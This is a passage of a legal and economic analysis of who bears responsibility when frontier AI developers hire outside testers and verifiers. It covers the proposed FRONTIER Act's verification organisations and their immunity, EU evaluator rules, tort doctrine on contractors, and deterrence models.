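The IVO has a broader task than a compliance auditor. It must judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation are adequate, so it could object to the easy questionnaire that the auditor would have to accept. Its standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO must therefore make the difficult judgment of whether benefits such as faster drug research outweigh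 a small chance of disaster.

A very large developer would choose its IVO from those the Under Secretary has licensed. The duty to hire one would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client, so it would never take effect if no IVO qualified. The IVO would decide how often to report, subject to the six-month minimum, and would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This is better for verification than the auditor's procedure, because the developer cannot edit the report before the regulator sees it.

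If the IVO delivered a report on 1 March, for example, the developer would have until 15 March to describe in writing what it had done or intended to do about its recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions were adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the main findings that included the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

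The IVO would also have to report within seven days if new information overturned an earlier favourable finding. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether the developer had carried out the recommendations.

**Outside testing of models.** Under the bill, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer "carries out" a list of activities, including using a third party to assess the risk of a model exceeding its risk thresholds. This wording is firmer than California's, because a developer that uses no third party would have no such activity to describe. But the bill does not specify how often third parties must test, which models they must cover or what access they need, so a developer could probably comply with one small test a year. In its transparency report on each new model, the developer need only disclose the extent to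 which it used a third party.

### Could a developer ignore its verifier?

Suppose an independent verification organization (IVO) finds a company's biological tests too weak and recommends three months of laboratory work before the next release. The company considers this excessive, repeats its old tests and releases the model on schedule.

Under Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a very large developer would pay up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The violations are failing to retain an IVO, refusing it access, not answering its reports, not obtaining an extra assessment ordered by the Under Secretary, not publishing what the bill requires, and making a material misrepresentation in the developer's report to the Under Secretary. The list does not include failing to carry out a recommendation or to reach an acceptable level of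 mitigation.

So within the 14 days, the company could tell the IVO that it planned to repeat its existing tests with a few more questions. The IVO could call this inadequate, and the company would have to pass that opinion on. Six months later the IVO could make the same finding again. Section 5 would impose no fine as long as the company answered truthfully and on time.

The section can arguably be read more strictly. It mentions "corrective action obligations", which suggests that the drafters thought it contained some. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction to enforce any of its provisions. Finally, the developer must describe what it is doing "to implement" the recommendations, and a court might read this as requiring it to implement them.

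The narrower reading fits the text better. The sentence creates a duty to write to the IVO. When the drafters wanted to require action, they said so explicitly, as in section 4, which requires a developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework.

That part of section 4 provides one indirect way to penalize a developer for ignoring the IVO's recommendations. A developer that broke its own framework could be fined up to $1 million a day, and ignoring the recommendations would be a violation if the framework included a promise to follow them. No company has to make that promise, though the Under Secretary, who sets minimum requirements for frameworks, might be able to require it.

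The bill also requires the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". These might bind developers, but they appear among the rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, so the corrective action may be the verifier's. The penalty clause in section 5 also lists only subsections of the Act and does not mention rules made under it.

Section 8, on emergency orders, is the most forceful provision. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. A company that disobeyed an order could have to pay up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would describe any corrective action that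 could remove the danger, so a recommendation the company had been free to ignore could become a condition for lifting a ban.

How often this would happen depends on how "imminent" is read. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of a large disaster. Read literally, the definition would cover almost any serious weakness in an existing model. But under section 5, IVOs are to refer only those failures that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, which implies that some failures do not.

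The Secretary would also have to work quickly, because a first, provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings. Section 8 would suit a case where a model is about to help someone build a weapon, but would be poorly suited to dealing with a company that keeps putting off better tests.

Section 9 of the bill contains no penalty for inadequate safety. It would also bar states from creating one through new rules on developers' risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting, though states could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers.

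The nonprofit Fathom, which supports the bill, says the bill holds both AI companies and their verifiers (IVOs) accountable for adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. This is more accurate for the verifiers than for the companies. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified falls short, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. In that case, the developer has broken no rule in section 5. An IVO would make poor safety work easier to discover, but if there is no sanction for poor work, making it easier to discover does not add to deterrence. Deterrence would then depend on bad publicity, the threat of an emergency order and any liability under the general law.

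A private firm should not have the power to stop another company's product, so the IVO's recommendations should not be binding by themselves. American courts have been uneasy about giving private parties binding authority over others in their industry since *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners set hours and wages for everyone. The bill already sends every report to the Under Secretary, who could decide which recommendations the developer must follow and give it a chance to object. Those recommendations would be enforceable if the bill added a sentence making it an offence to disobey the Under Secretary's decision.

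### Rival bills, and a bill under revision

A competing House bill would give the decision to the government from the start. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, extendable by another 30. Developers would then generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

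The developer would not hire the reviewer and could not choose it. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. A 30-day limit could also strain the NSA's capacity, and the exception for missed deadlines would let models through unreviewed if the agency were overworked.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would create a duty that is hard to contract out. Companies would have to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. A contractor could build and test the switch, but the company would have to be able to use it immediately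 without depending on a contractor.

The FRONTIER Act may change before anyone votes on it. The U.S. House of Representatives sent it to two committees the day it was introduced. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would replace the ban on state rules with a federal minimum, so that states could keep laws more protective than the Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not yet released the full text.

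As introduced, the bill would probably replace Illinois's compulsory audit with a similar federal one. The revision would make the federal requirements a minimum, so Illinois could keep any stricter rules, and another state could make it an offence to ignore a verifier's recommendation.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, consider it unclear what they will do about AI. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects them to press for rules on frontier models but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and need to be reintroduced.

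### The European Union: outside evaluators, with two exceptions

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider, the Act's term for the company that puts the model on the market, must evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not require the provider to use outsiders for any of this work.

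A provider that signs the European Commission's Code of Practice agrees, under its Safety and Security chapter, to have independent external evaluators test its model in addition to its own tests. The provider may choose the evaluators, but they need expertise in the risk concerned, the technical skill to run evaluations, and adequate security.

A signatory may do without them in two cases. One is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that has passed a full assessment. This spares a company from commissioning the same tests for every minor update, though the company is the first to judge whether the update is minor.

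The other exception applies when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception gives a company that wants to avoid scrutiny some reason to offer terms that good evaluators will refuse, such as only a week's access or a ban on publishing. A sham search does not qualify under the Code, but the Commission would have to detect it.

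Signatories to the Code also agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release to look for dangers that earlier tests missed. The company does not have to hire these evaluators.

A provider that hires evaluators must still meet its other duties under Article 55. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way, and it could try to do so with internal tests alone. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Because the fine is for breaching the Act itself, a provider can be fined for poor safety work as well as for missing paperwork.

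### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies undertook to have internal controls and an external auditor. The Associated Press described the accord as self-policing. It is voluntary, so a company that never appointed an auditor would not break any law, and appointing one does not count towards any legal duty. The same auditor might well do the annual audit in Illinois from 2028, however.

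### Which duties a hire can satisfy

Under all of these laws and bills, hiring a third party satisfies, at most, a duty to obtain outside review. The table separates those duties from work that staff or contractors may do and from what only the developer can do.

| What satisfies the duty | Duty | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| **Hiring an outsider** | Annual audit of compliance | Illinois from 2028; FRONTIER Act, for large developers |
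| | Ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO | FRONTIER Act, for very large developers |
| | Independent evaluation of models | EU Code of Practice, unless an exception applies |
| **Work by staff or outsiders** | Testing models for dangerous capabilities | EU AI Act; frameworks under SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act |
| | Testing safeguards and the security of model weights | The same laws and bill |
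| | Drafting frameworks and reports on new models | The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act |
| **The developer's own conduct** | Following its framework when it decides whether to release a model | The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act |
| | Opening its records, systems and staff to a checker | Illinois from 2028; FRONTIER Act |
| | Answering an IVO's recommendations truthfully and on time | FRONTIER Act, for very large developers |
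| | Reporting serious incidents by the deadline | The three state laws, the EU AI Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| | Obeying an order to suspend or shut down a model | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act |

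## Who is legally responsible when the hired party fails?

Suppose the testing firm in the earlier example misses a dangerous capability. The developer releases the model, someone uses it to make a pathogen, and 200 people die. Their families can sue under tort law, which lets people claim money from those who wrongfully harm them. A regulator can fine the developer if it broke a safety statute. The developer and the firm can then argue under their contract about who pays. Each claim follows its own rules, so a developer might owe a fine even if it owes the families nothing.

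### The ordinary rule for contractors

In English and American law, a company is liable for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, but usually not for the negligence of an independent contractor. The usual justification is that the company orders a result but the contractor controls how the work is done. The contractor also runs its own business and can insure against its own mistakes.

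The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, sets out this rule in section 409 and its exceptions in sections 410 to 429. Its commentary repeats a court's remark that the rule matters mainly as "a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions". The Third Restatement covers the same ground in sections 55 to 65. Neither Restatement binds the courts, and states differ on which exceptions they accept.

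Under the ordinary rule, the families would have to show that the developer itself was careless. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer already owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A developer that hires a tester can still be careless. It might choose a firm with no biologists, dictate the wrong questions, or allow a week for work that needs two months. The developer also decides whether to release the model, so it can't blame the tester if it ignored a worrying result.

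The rule matters most when the developer behaved sensibly. Suppose it chose a respected firm and gave that firm full access and enough time, but one of the firm's specialists marked the answers without reading them. The developer would have a good defence, whereas it would be liable if its own employee had made the same mistake.

The families could still sue the firm. Under section 324A of the Second Restatement, someone who carelessly performs safety work for a client can be liable to strangers who suffer physical harm, for example if he took over a duty the client owed them. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court let a claim over an exploding extinguisher proceed against Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved the design. But a small testing firm might have only a few million dollars to pay 200 families.

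### When the hirer is liable anyway

A non-delegable duty closes this gap. Despite the name, the hirer may delegate the work but is liable if the contractor does it carelessly.

One such duty arises when a statute requires specific safety precautions (section 424). In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed and she hit another car. She had paid a mechanic to overhaul the brakes and had no reason to think he had done it badly. California's Supreme Court still held her liable, because state law required her to keep her brakes in good order and she couldn't delegate that duty to a mechanic.

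The families might argue that a developer subject to California's SB 53 is in the same position as the driver. The developer had to follow its safety framework, in which it promised a biological test, and the contractor did the test badly. But the brake law required a particular precaution, while SB 53 mostly lets developers write their own. A court might also find that the developer complied with its promise to test even though the test was poor. The families could not sue under SB 53 itself, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

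Another exception covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting (section 427A). Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add to the list and typically don't apply this kind of liability to makers of dangerous objects once the objects have left their control. The exception also depends on the danger of the contractor's own work, and asking a model questions is much less dangerous than blasting.

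This exception fits better when the test itself causes the harm. In one of their examples, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. If an outside firm had run that test, the machines' owners could argue that the developer was liable for the firm's carelessness. They could also rely on a second exception, for work that carries a "peculiar risk" unless someone takes special precautions (sections 416 and 427). This one is easier to satisfy because it also covers work that is safe when done carefully. Neither exception covers carelessness unrelated to the special danger, such as a tester hitting a cyclist on the way to the laboratory.

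Product liability could make a developer responsible more directly. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), Ford argued that its dealer might have caused a brake defect while preparing the car for sale. California's Supreme Court ruled that Ford could not delegate its duty to deliver cars free from dangerous defects. By the same reasoning, a developer could not escape liability for a defective model by blaming the outsider that tested it.

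It is unsettled whether an AI model is a product. van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that the most common answer for software was no, unless it came inside a physical product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed, but that early ruling does not bind other courts. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would declare frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether the testers who attacked it had enough independence, expertise, time and access. Hiring outsiders for a rushed test could therefore count against the developer.

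No known court decision settles whether an AI developer is liable for an outside tester's carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on any kind of liability for developers of general-purpose AI. For now, lawyers have to reason by analogy from cases about cars and fire extinguishers.

### The British test in *Woodland v Essex*

In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the council, as education authority, would be liable for any negligence by the staff of a contractor it had used for school swimming lessons. Annie Woodland, a ten-year-old pupil, had suffered serious brain damage during a lesson in 2000. Lord Sumption described a non-delegable duty as one of "procuring the careful performance of work delegated to others" and set out five conditions for it.

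| Condition | The pupil | A member of the public harmed by an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection | Met, because she was a child | Arguable, because the public cannot inspect the model |
| An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's care and implies a duty to protect her | Met by the school's relationship with its pupil | Not met |
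| The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs the duty | Met | Met |
| The defendant has given the contractor part of its protective duty, along with care of the claimant | Met during the lesson | Not met, because the firm has charge of a model and not of people |
| The contractor was negligent in the task it took over | Left for a later trial | Met if the firm tested carelessly |

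The families would fail this test. Even paying users would probably fail, because a subscription doesn't put them in the developer's care.

Lord Sumption treated dangerous work as a separate category, which English courts interpret narrowly. In *Honeywill & Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), photographers set fire to a cinema with a magnesium flash, and the Court of Appeal held the company that had hired them liable. In *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008), the same court limited that rule to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take, so it would not cover a careful biological test. In Britain, the families' best options would therefore be to sue the developer for its own negligence, if they can find any, or to sue the testing firm.

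### How regulators write retained responsibility into rules

A legislature can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating who answers to the regulator. American nuclear rules do this for quality assurance, the checks that a power plant's parts and construction meet the required standard. Under Criterion I of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, a company applying for a licence may delegate its quality assurance programme to contractors, agents or consultants but "shall retain responsibility" for it. The same duties continue once the company has the licence.

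Appendix B supports this with practical requirements. Criterion VII requires the company to assess its contractors' quality control at intervals that suit the importance and complexity of what they supply. Criterion I requires quality assurance staff to be independent enough of cost and schedule pressures. The company therefore has to look for a contractor's mistakes before they cause an accident.

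The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies the principle to banks, insurers and other financial firms that rely on outside technology suppliers. Under Article 28, these firms "shall, at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting their obligations. If a bank's cloud supplier fails, the bank still has to report the incident and restore its services. The bank remains responsible for as long as the arrangement lasts, whereas the French conscript was responsible for his replacement for only a year.

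DORA also requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. For critical services, they must secure rights to inspect the supplier and plan how they would stop using it. EU authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly and can impose daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover. These suppliers therefore answer to a regulator as well, but this does not reduce the financial firm's own responsibility.

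Clauses like these determine whom the regulator pursues. They don't automatically give injured people a right to sue, though a court may consider a breach when deciding whether a company was negligent.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, has no general clause of this kind for developers, but section 4 has much the same effect because it requires developers to implement and comply with their frameworks and fines them if they don't. The annual auditor must examine whether senior staff have the power to make the company's contractors follow the framework. Section 8 makes an emergency order binding on anyone who knows of it and works with the developer on the suspended activity. A contractor that kept a banned model running could face the same fine as the developer, up to $10 million a day.

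A developer's responsibility for a contractor's work is weaker where a rule depends on what the developer knew. The bill forbids a developer from knowingly making inaccurate statements in its report on a new model, but excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that honestly published a contractor's wrong result would not break that rule. It might have broken its framework by accepting the test that produced the result, but the regulator would have to prove that separately.

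### What a contract can and cannot move

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses if someone makes a claim against that party. A *liability cap* limits how much one party can recover from the other, and a *disclaimer* is a statement by one party denying responsibility for some kind of loss. Companies can use all three to divide costs between themselves, but not to take away the rights of people who never signed the contract.

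Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer pays the testing firm $500,000 and the firm promises an indemnity capped at its fee. If the families win $300 million from the developer, it can recover $500,000 from the firm and bears the other $299.5 million. If the firm had $4 million in assets and insurance, removing the cap would still leave the developer bearing $296 million, because the firm would go bankrupt. A regulator could fine the developer whatever the contract said, and courts may refuse to enforce a promise to reimburse such a fine.

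The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, claims in its model bill that developers "routinely" use business contracts to disclaim liability and shift it to companies that supply or use their models, and that these companies have limited ability to test the models. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) makes the same claim about smaller providers and startups. Neither document cites a contract.

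The standard commercial terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 broadly capped the developer's liability at the customer's fees for the previous twelve months. They also required customers to cover certain claims arising from the customers' own data or misuse. But both companies promised to defend customers against certain copyright claims, which moves some liability back to the developer. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

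The claim is most convincing when the injured person sues the smaller firm. A startup might pay $100,000 a year for a model and build a chemistry assistant on it. If an injured user won $2 million from the startup, the cap could limit what the startup recovers from the developer to $100,000, even if the fault lay in the model. But the user could have sued the developer instead, because the user had not agreed to a cap with it. The contract doesn't remove the developer's responsibility to people outside it, although it leaves a large cost with the startup.

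The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would let the user recover full damages from any company in the "value chain" whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A company that paid could then claim contributions from the others. The bill would also void promises by companies in the chain to indemnify a developer. It defines the chain to include designing, training and deploying a model but does not mention testing, so a testing firm's promise to indemnify a developer would probably remain valid.

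The Future of Life Institute's other proposal would make a developer liable, even without proof of negligence or a defect, for catastrophic harm, including any event that kills at least 100 people. The contractor rule would then make no difference to the 200 families, because they would no longer have to show who had been careless.

### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers are responsible but immune

Under section 5(d) of the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organization (IVO) that subcontracts part of an assessment remains "fully responsible" for all of it, including the certifications its lead partner signs. But section 5(q) protects a licensed IVO from almost every lawsuit if a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materializes.

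Suppose an IVO hires a specialist laboratory to judge how well a developer tests for biological risks. The laboratory does poor work, the IVO signs the report without checking it, and the 200 deaths follow. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would treat the failure as the IVO's own and might have to revoke its licence. The victims' families could not sue the IVO for negligence.

To win against the IVO, a plaintiff would have to prove "willful misconduct" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. The U.S. House bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, a person must act intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly lack a legal or factual justification, and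 disregard a known or obvious risk so great that the harm is highly likely to outweigh the benefit. An IVO that signed without reading the evidence because it was busy would probably escape liability, since it had no wrongful purpose.

Two procedural rules would make the case harder still. An IVO that met its obligations under the section and followed all applicable regulations and guidance could not, as a matter of law, have committed willful misconduct. The families would have no access to the IVO's internal documents until the court had resolved any motion to dismiss, so they would have to make a plausible case about its intentions mainly from a redacted public report.

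The exception to the verifier's immunity applies only to death and serious physical injury. If a cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of property without hurting anyone, the owners could not sue the verifier even if it had taken a bribe to approve the developer's safeguards. Prosecutors could still bring charges, because the immunity covers claims for loss and federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a government agency.

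The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that an IVO stays fully responsible for subcontracted work but doesn't mention the immunity. Together, the two provisions make the IVO responsible to the regulator but rarely to victims. The regulator's powers are also limited, because although Section 5 forbids an IVO from knowingly making material misrepresentations, its fines apply only to developers.

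The laboratory, as an unlicensed subcontractor, may have no immunity, because the bill protects "an IVO", which it defines as a licensed organisation. The bill says that a subcontractor will "stand in the place" of the IVO, but the rest of that sentence concerns obligations. If a court read the sentence as covering only obligations, the families could sue the laboratory for ordinary negligence but not the larger firm that hired it and signed the report. Specialists might refuse such work or charge much more for it. The compliance auditors that large developers must hire would have no statutory immunity, although their task is narrower.

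The best argument for the immunity is that nobody suitable would take the work without it. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from a developer and faces a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of having to pay $10 billion. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, twice its fee, and an insurer may not offer enough cover at any price. A firm with few assets might still accept, because it could go bankrupt and leave most of the damages unpaid. Well-funded firms that could afford good staff would be the most likely to refuse.

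English law offers some support for this worry. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a ship with a cracked hull sank after a surveyor let it sail with temporary repairs. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed no duty of care to the owners of the lost cargo, partly because liability might make such bodies more defensive and distract them from their work on safety at sea. That claim concerned property, but in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a home-built aircraft as fit to fly did owe a duty to a passenger who was injured in it. The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from negligence claims for both property loss and personal injury.

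Supporters can also point out that the developer created the danger, has far more money and gets no immunity. Section 9 of the bill preserves generally applicable state laws, which would include ordinary negligence law. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that IVOs would have reason to do good work because they would want to protect their track record and could lose their licence for biased or shoddy work.

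One argument against the immunity is that losing a licence does nothing for the families and might not deter a firm that planned to leave the business anyway. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, warns that under Illinois's audit law, only "the uncertain prospect" of tort liability would eventually discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. He favours federal licensing as a stronger check, but the bill would add licensing while removing nearly all of the verifier's own tort liability. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold, in the comments on liability and insurance in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (2025), call safe harbours that limit tort liability "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks is uncertain and reliable safeguards are lacking. They were writing about safe harbours in general, but the warning applies well to this one. The immunity is also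 hard to reconcile with the hope of Fathom, which supports the bill, that verifiers will be "accountable for real-world outcomes".

The FRONTIER Act borrows its definition of willful misconduct from the law on vaccines and emergency medical products but, unlike that law, creates no fund to compensate people with serious injuries.

The immunity creates a more serious problem when combined with the contractor rule. The developer could defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that a licensed IVO had examined its safeguards and found them adequate. This defense might fail, since courts usually treat regulatory compliance as necessary but not sufficient. But if a jury accepted that the developer had reasonably relied on the IVO, and the IVO's mistake was merely careless, the families could recover from no one unless an exception such as a non-delegable duty applied or a subcontractor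 was also at fault.

The possible damages far exceed an IVO's fee, which justifies limiting what it pays for an honest mistake. That doesn't justify shielding an IVO from claims by people whose property is destroyed because it knowingly signed a false report. The case for immunity also assumes that the developer will pay instead, so if Congress keeps the immunity, it should make the developer liable to victims for the IVO's carelessness.

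## Does a developer still have reason to take care after hiring others?

A company that expects to be held liable for an accident has a reason to prevent it. If the law moves liability from a developer to the testing firm it hires, the developer loses most of that reason. The public may then be less protected, because the testing firm may have too little money for the threat of a lawsuit to affect how it works. If the developer stays liable, it has to be able to tell good testing from bad.

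### What care is worth to the party that pays

In the standard economic model of accidents, one party spends *x* dollars on care. The chance of harm, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, and if harm occurs the party has to pay *L*. It chooses *x* to minimise its total expected cost:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*.

The party keeps adding care as long as another dollar spent saves more than a dollar in expected payments. If what it must pay, *L*, equals the total harm to everyone, *H*, it treats other people's losses as its own, and the level of care that costs the party least also costs society least. If *L* is smaller than *H*, the party takes too little care.

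Suppose a $20 million test would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The test would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. A developer that would have to pay the full $10 billion, and could afford to, will buy it.

Now suppose the law lets the developer pass both the duty and the liability to a contractor with $50 million in assets. The contractor can't lose more than it owns, so the test reduces its expected loss by only 0.5 per cent of $50 million, or $250,000, and it skips the test. Only a contractor with more than $4 billion to lose would gain from paying for the test. The developer now owes the victims nothing, so it has no financial reason to insist on the test either.

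If the developer stays liable, it again has reason to take care, provided it can judge the contractor's work. Suppose that a careless test is worthless and that the contractor does the test properly with probability *q*. The test then saves the developer an expected *q* × $50 million and costs $20 million, so the developer should buy it only if *q* is above 40 per cent. The developer also has a reason to supervise. If spending $5 million on specialists to watch the work and repeat part of it raises *q* from 50 to 90 per cent, the expected saving rises from $25 million to $45 million.

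A developer that is liable for its contractor's mistakes would spend that $5 million. Under the ordinary contractor rule, a developer is liable only for its own carelessness, so it might supervise only as much as a court would consider reasonable.

The contractor needs a reason of its own to work carefully. If it could save $15 million by asking the model easy questions, an expected liability of $250,000 would not stop it. The developer could hold back half of the fee, $10 million, until its own specialists had repeated a sample of the test. That is still less than the contractor would save, so the developer would have to hold back more or watch the work as it happens.

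### When the liable party cannot pay

A party is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In the model, *L* becomes the smaller of the harm and the party's assets, so the party takes too little care against any harm it couldn't pay for.

A large company can exploit this by leaving dangerous work to small ones. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for signs of this in American industry between 1967 and 1980. They compared how fast the number of small companies grew in industries where workers faced greater or lesser long-term hazards, such as substances that cause cancer years later. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20 per cent.

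This fits the theory, but the study infers from the growth of small companies in hazardous industries that large companies were hiring them to escape claims. That growth may have had other causes, such as cheaper labour.

The law can make such hiring more or less attractive. Under the U.S. Oil Pollution Act of 1990, liability for a tanker spill generally falls on the ship's owner and operator rather than on the owner of the oil. An oil company that hires an independent tanker therefore faces less liability for a spill than one that uses its own ships. The company may still prefer to use its own ships if it trusts its crews more or worries about its reputation.

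For the largest harms, the developer may itself be judgment-proof. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the form of liability then matters. *Strict liability* makes a developer pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, while *negligence* makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would take everything the developer has, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has some reason to pick the safer one, because a jury might then find that it had taken reasonable care.

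In his second example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of damage and can choose between three safety regimes. The first three columns below are his figures, and the last two follow from them by multiplication.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
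| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one, because the developer can't lose more than $5 billion.

Under negligence, a developer that knows courts will accept the advanced regime as reasonable care can spend $50 million and owe nothing after a catastrophe, which is cheaper than the basic regime at $60 million. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant reason to adopt either of the two better regimes, but his figures support this only for the advanced regime. If courts demanded the comprehensive regime, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape an expected liability of at most $100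 million, so it would do better to adopt the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. Courts that demanded the comprehensive regime, which is the one society needs, would therefore get less care than courts that accepted the advanced regime.

Directors might fear bankruptcy more than these sums suggest, since they could lose their positions and reputations as well as their shares. But Ramakrishnan also describes how expecting bankruptcy could make a developer less careful. A developer that has already caused a huge harm may expect the victims' claims to bankrupt it. Until the courts decide, it has a reason to take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it has little left to lose.

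Negligence liability also gives a developer a reason to hire outsiders, since their work can serve as evidence of care. A company's lawyers can tell its executives that good testing offers some protection in court. Ramakrishnan says they could not make that argument under strict liability. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, has already raised testing in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly before releasing it.

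A developer that hires testers partly for their value in court will want a report that can persuade a jury. Good tests and persuasive reports often go together, but a famous firm with a week's access might impress a jury more than an obscure firm that tested for three months and found more problems.

### Fines and the chance of getting caught

Fines partly avoid the problem that a developer may be unable to pay for the damage it causes, as when a company with $5 billion causes $200 billion of damage. A regulator can fine the developer for skipping a test, without waiting for anyone to be hurt, and can keep the fine small enough for the developer to pay, such as $30 million.

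At $1 million a day, a developer could owe at most $30 million for a 30-day violation. If the work it skipped would have cost $10 million, breaking the rule saves money whenever the chance of detection is below one third. For a 10-day violation, the maximum fine is $10 million, so breaking the rule saves money unless detection is certain. Daily fines are therefore a weak deterrent to a developer that skips a test shortly before a release and does it a week later.

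Hiring a contractor can make a fine deter even less by making a violation harder to detect. Suppose the regulator would detect the violation 90 per cent of the time if the developer did no test, but only 10 per cent of the time if the developer bought a superficial test for $1 million. The developer has three choices.

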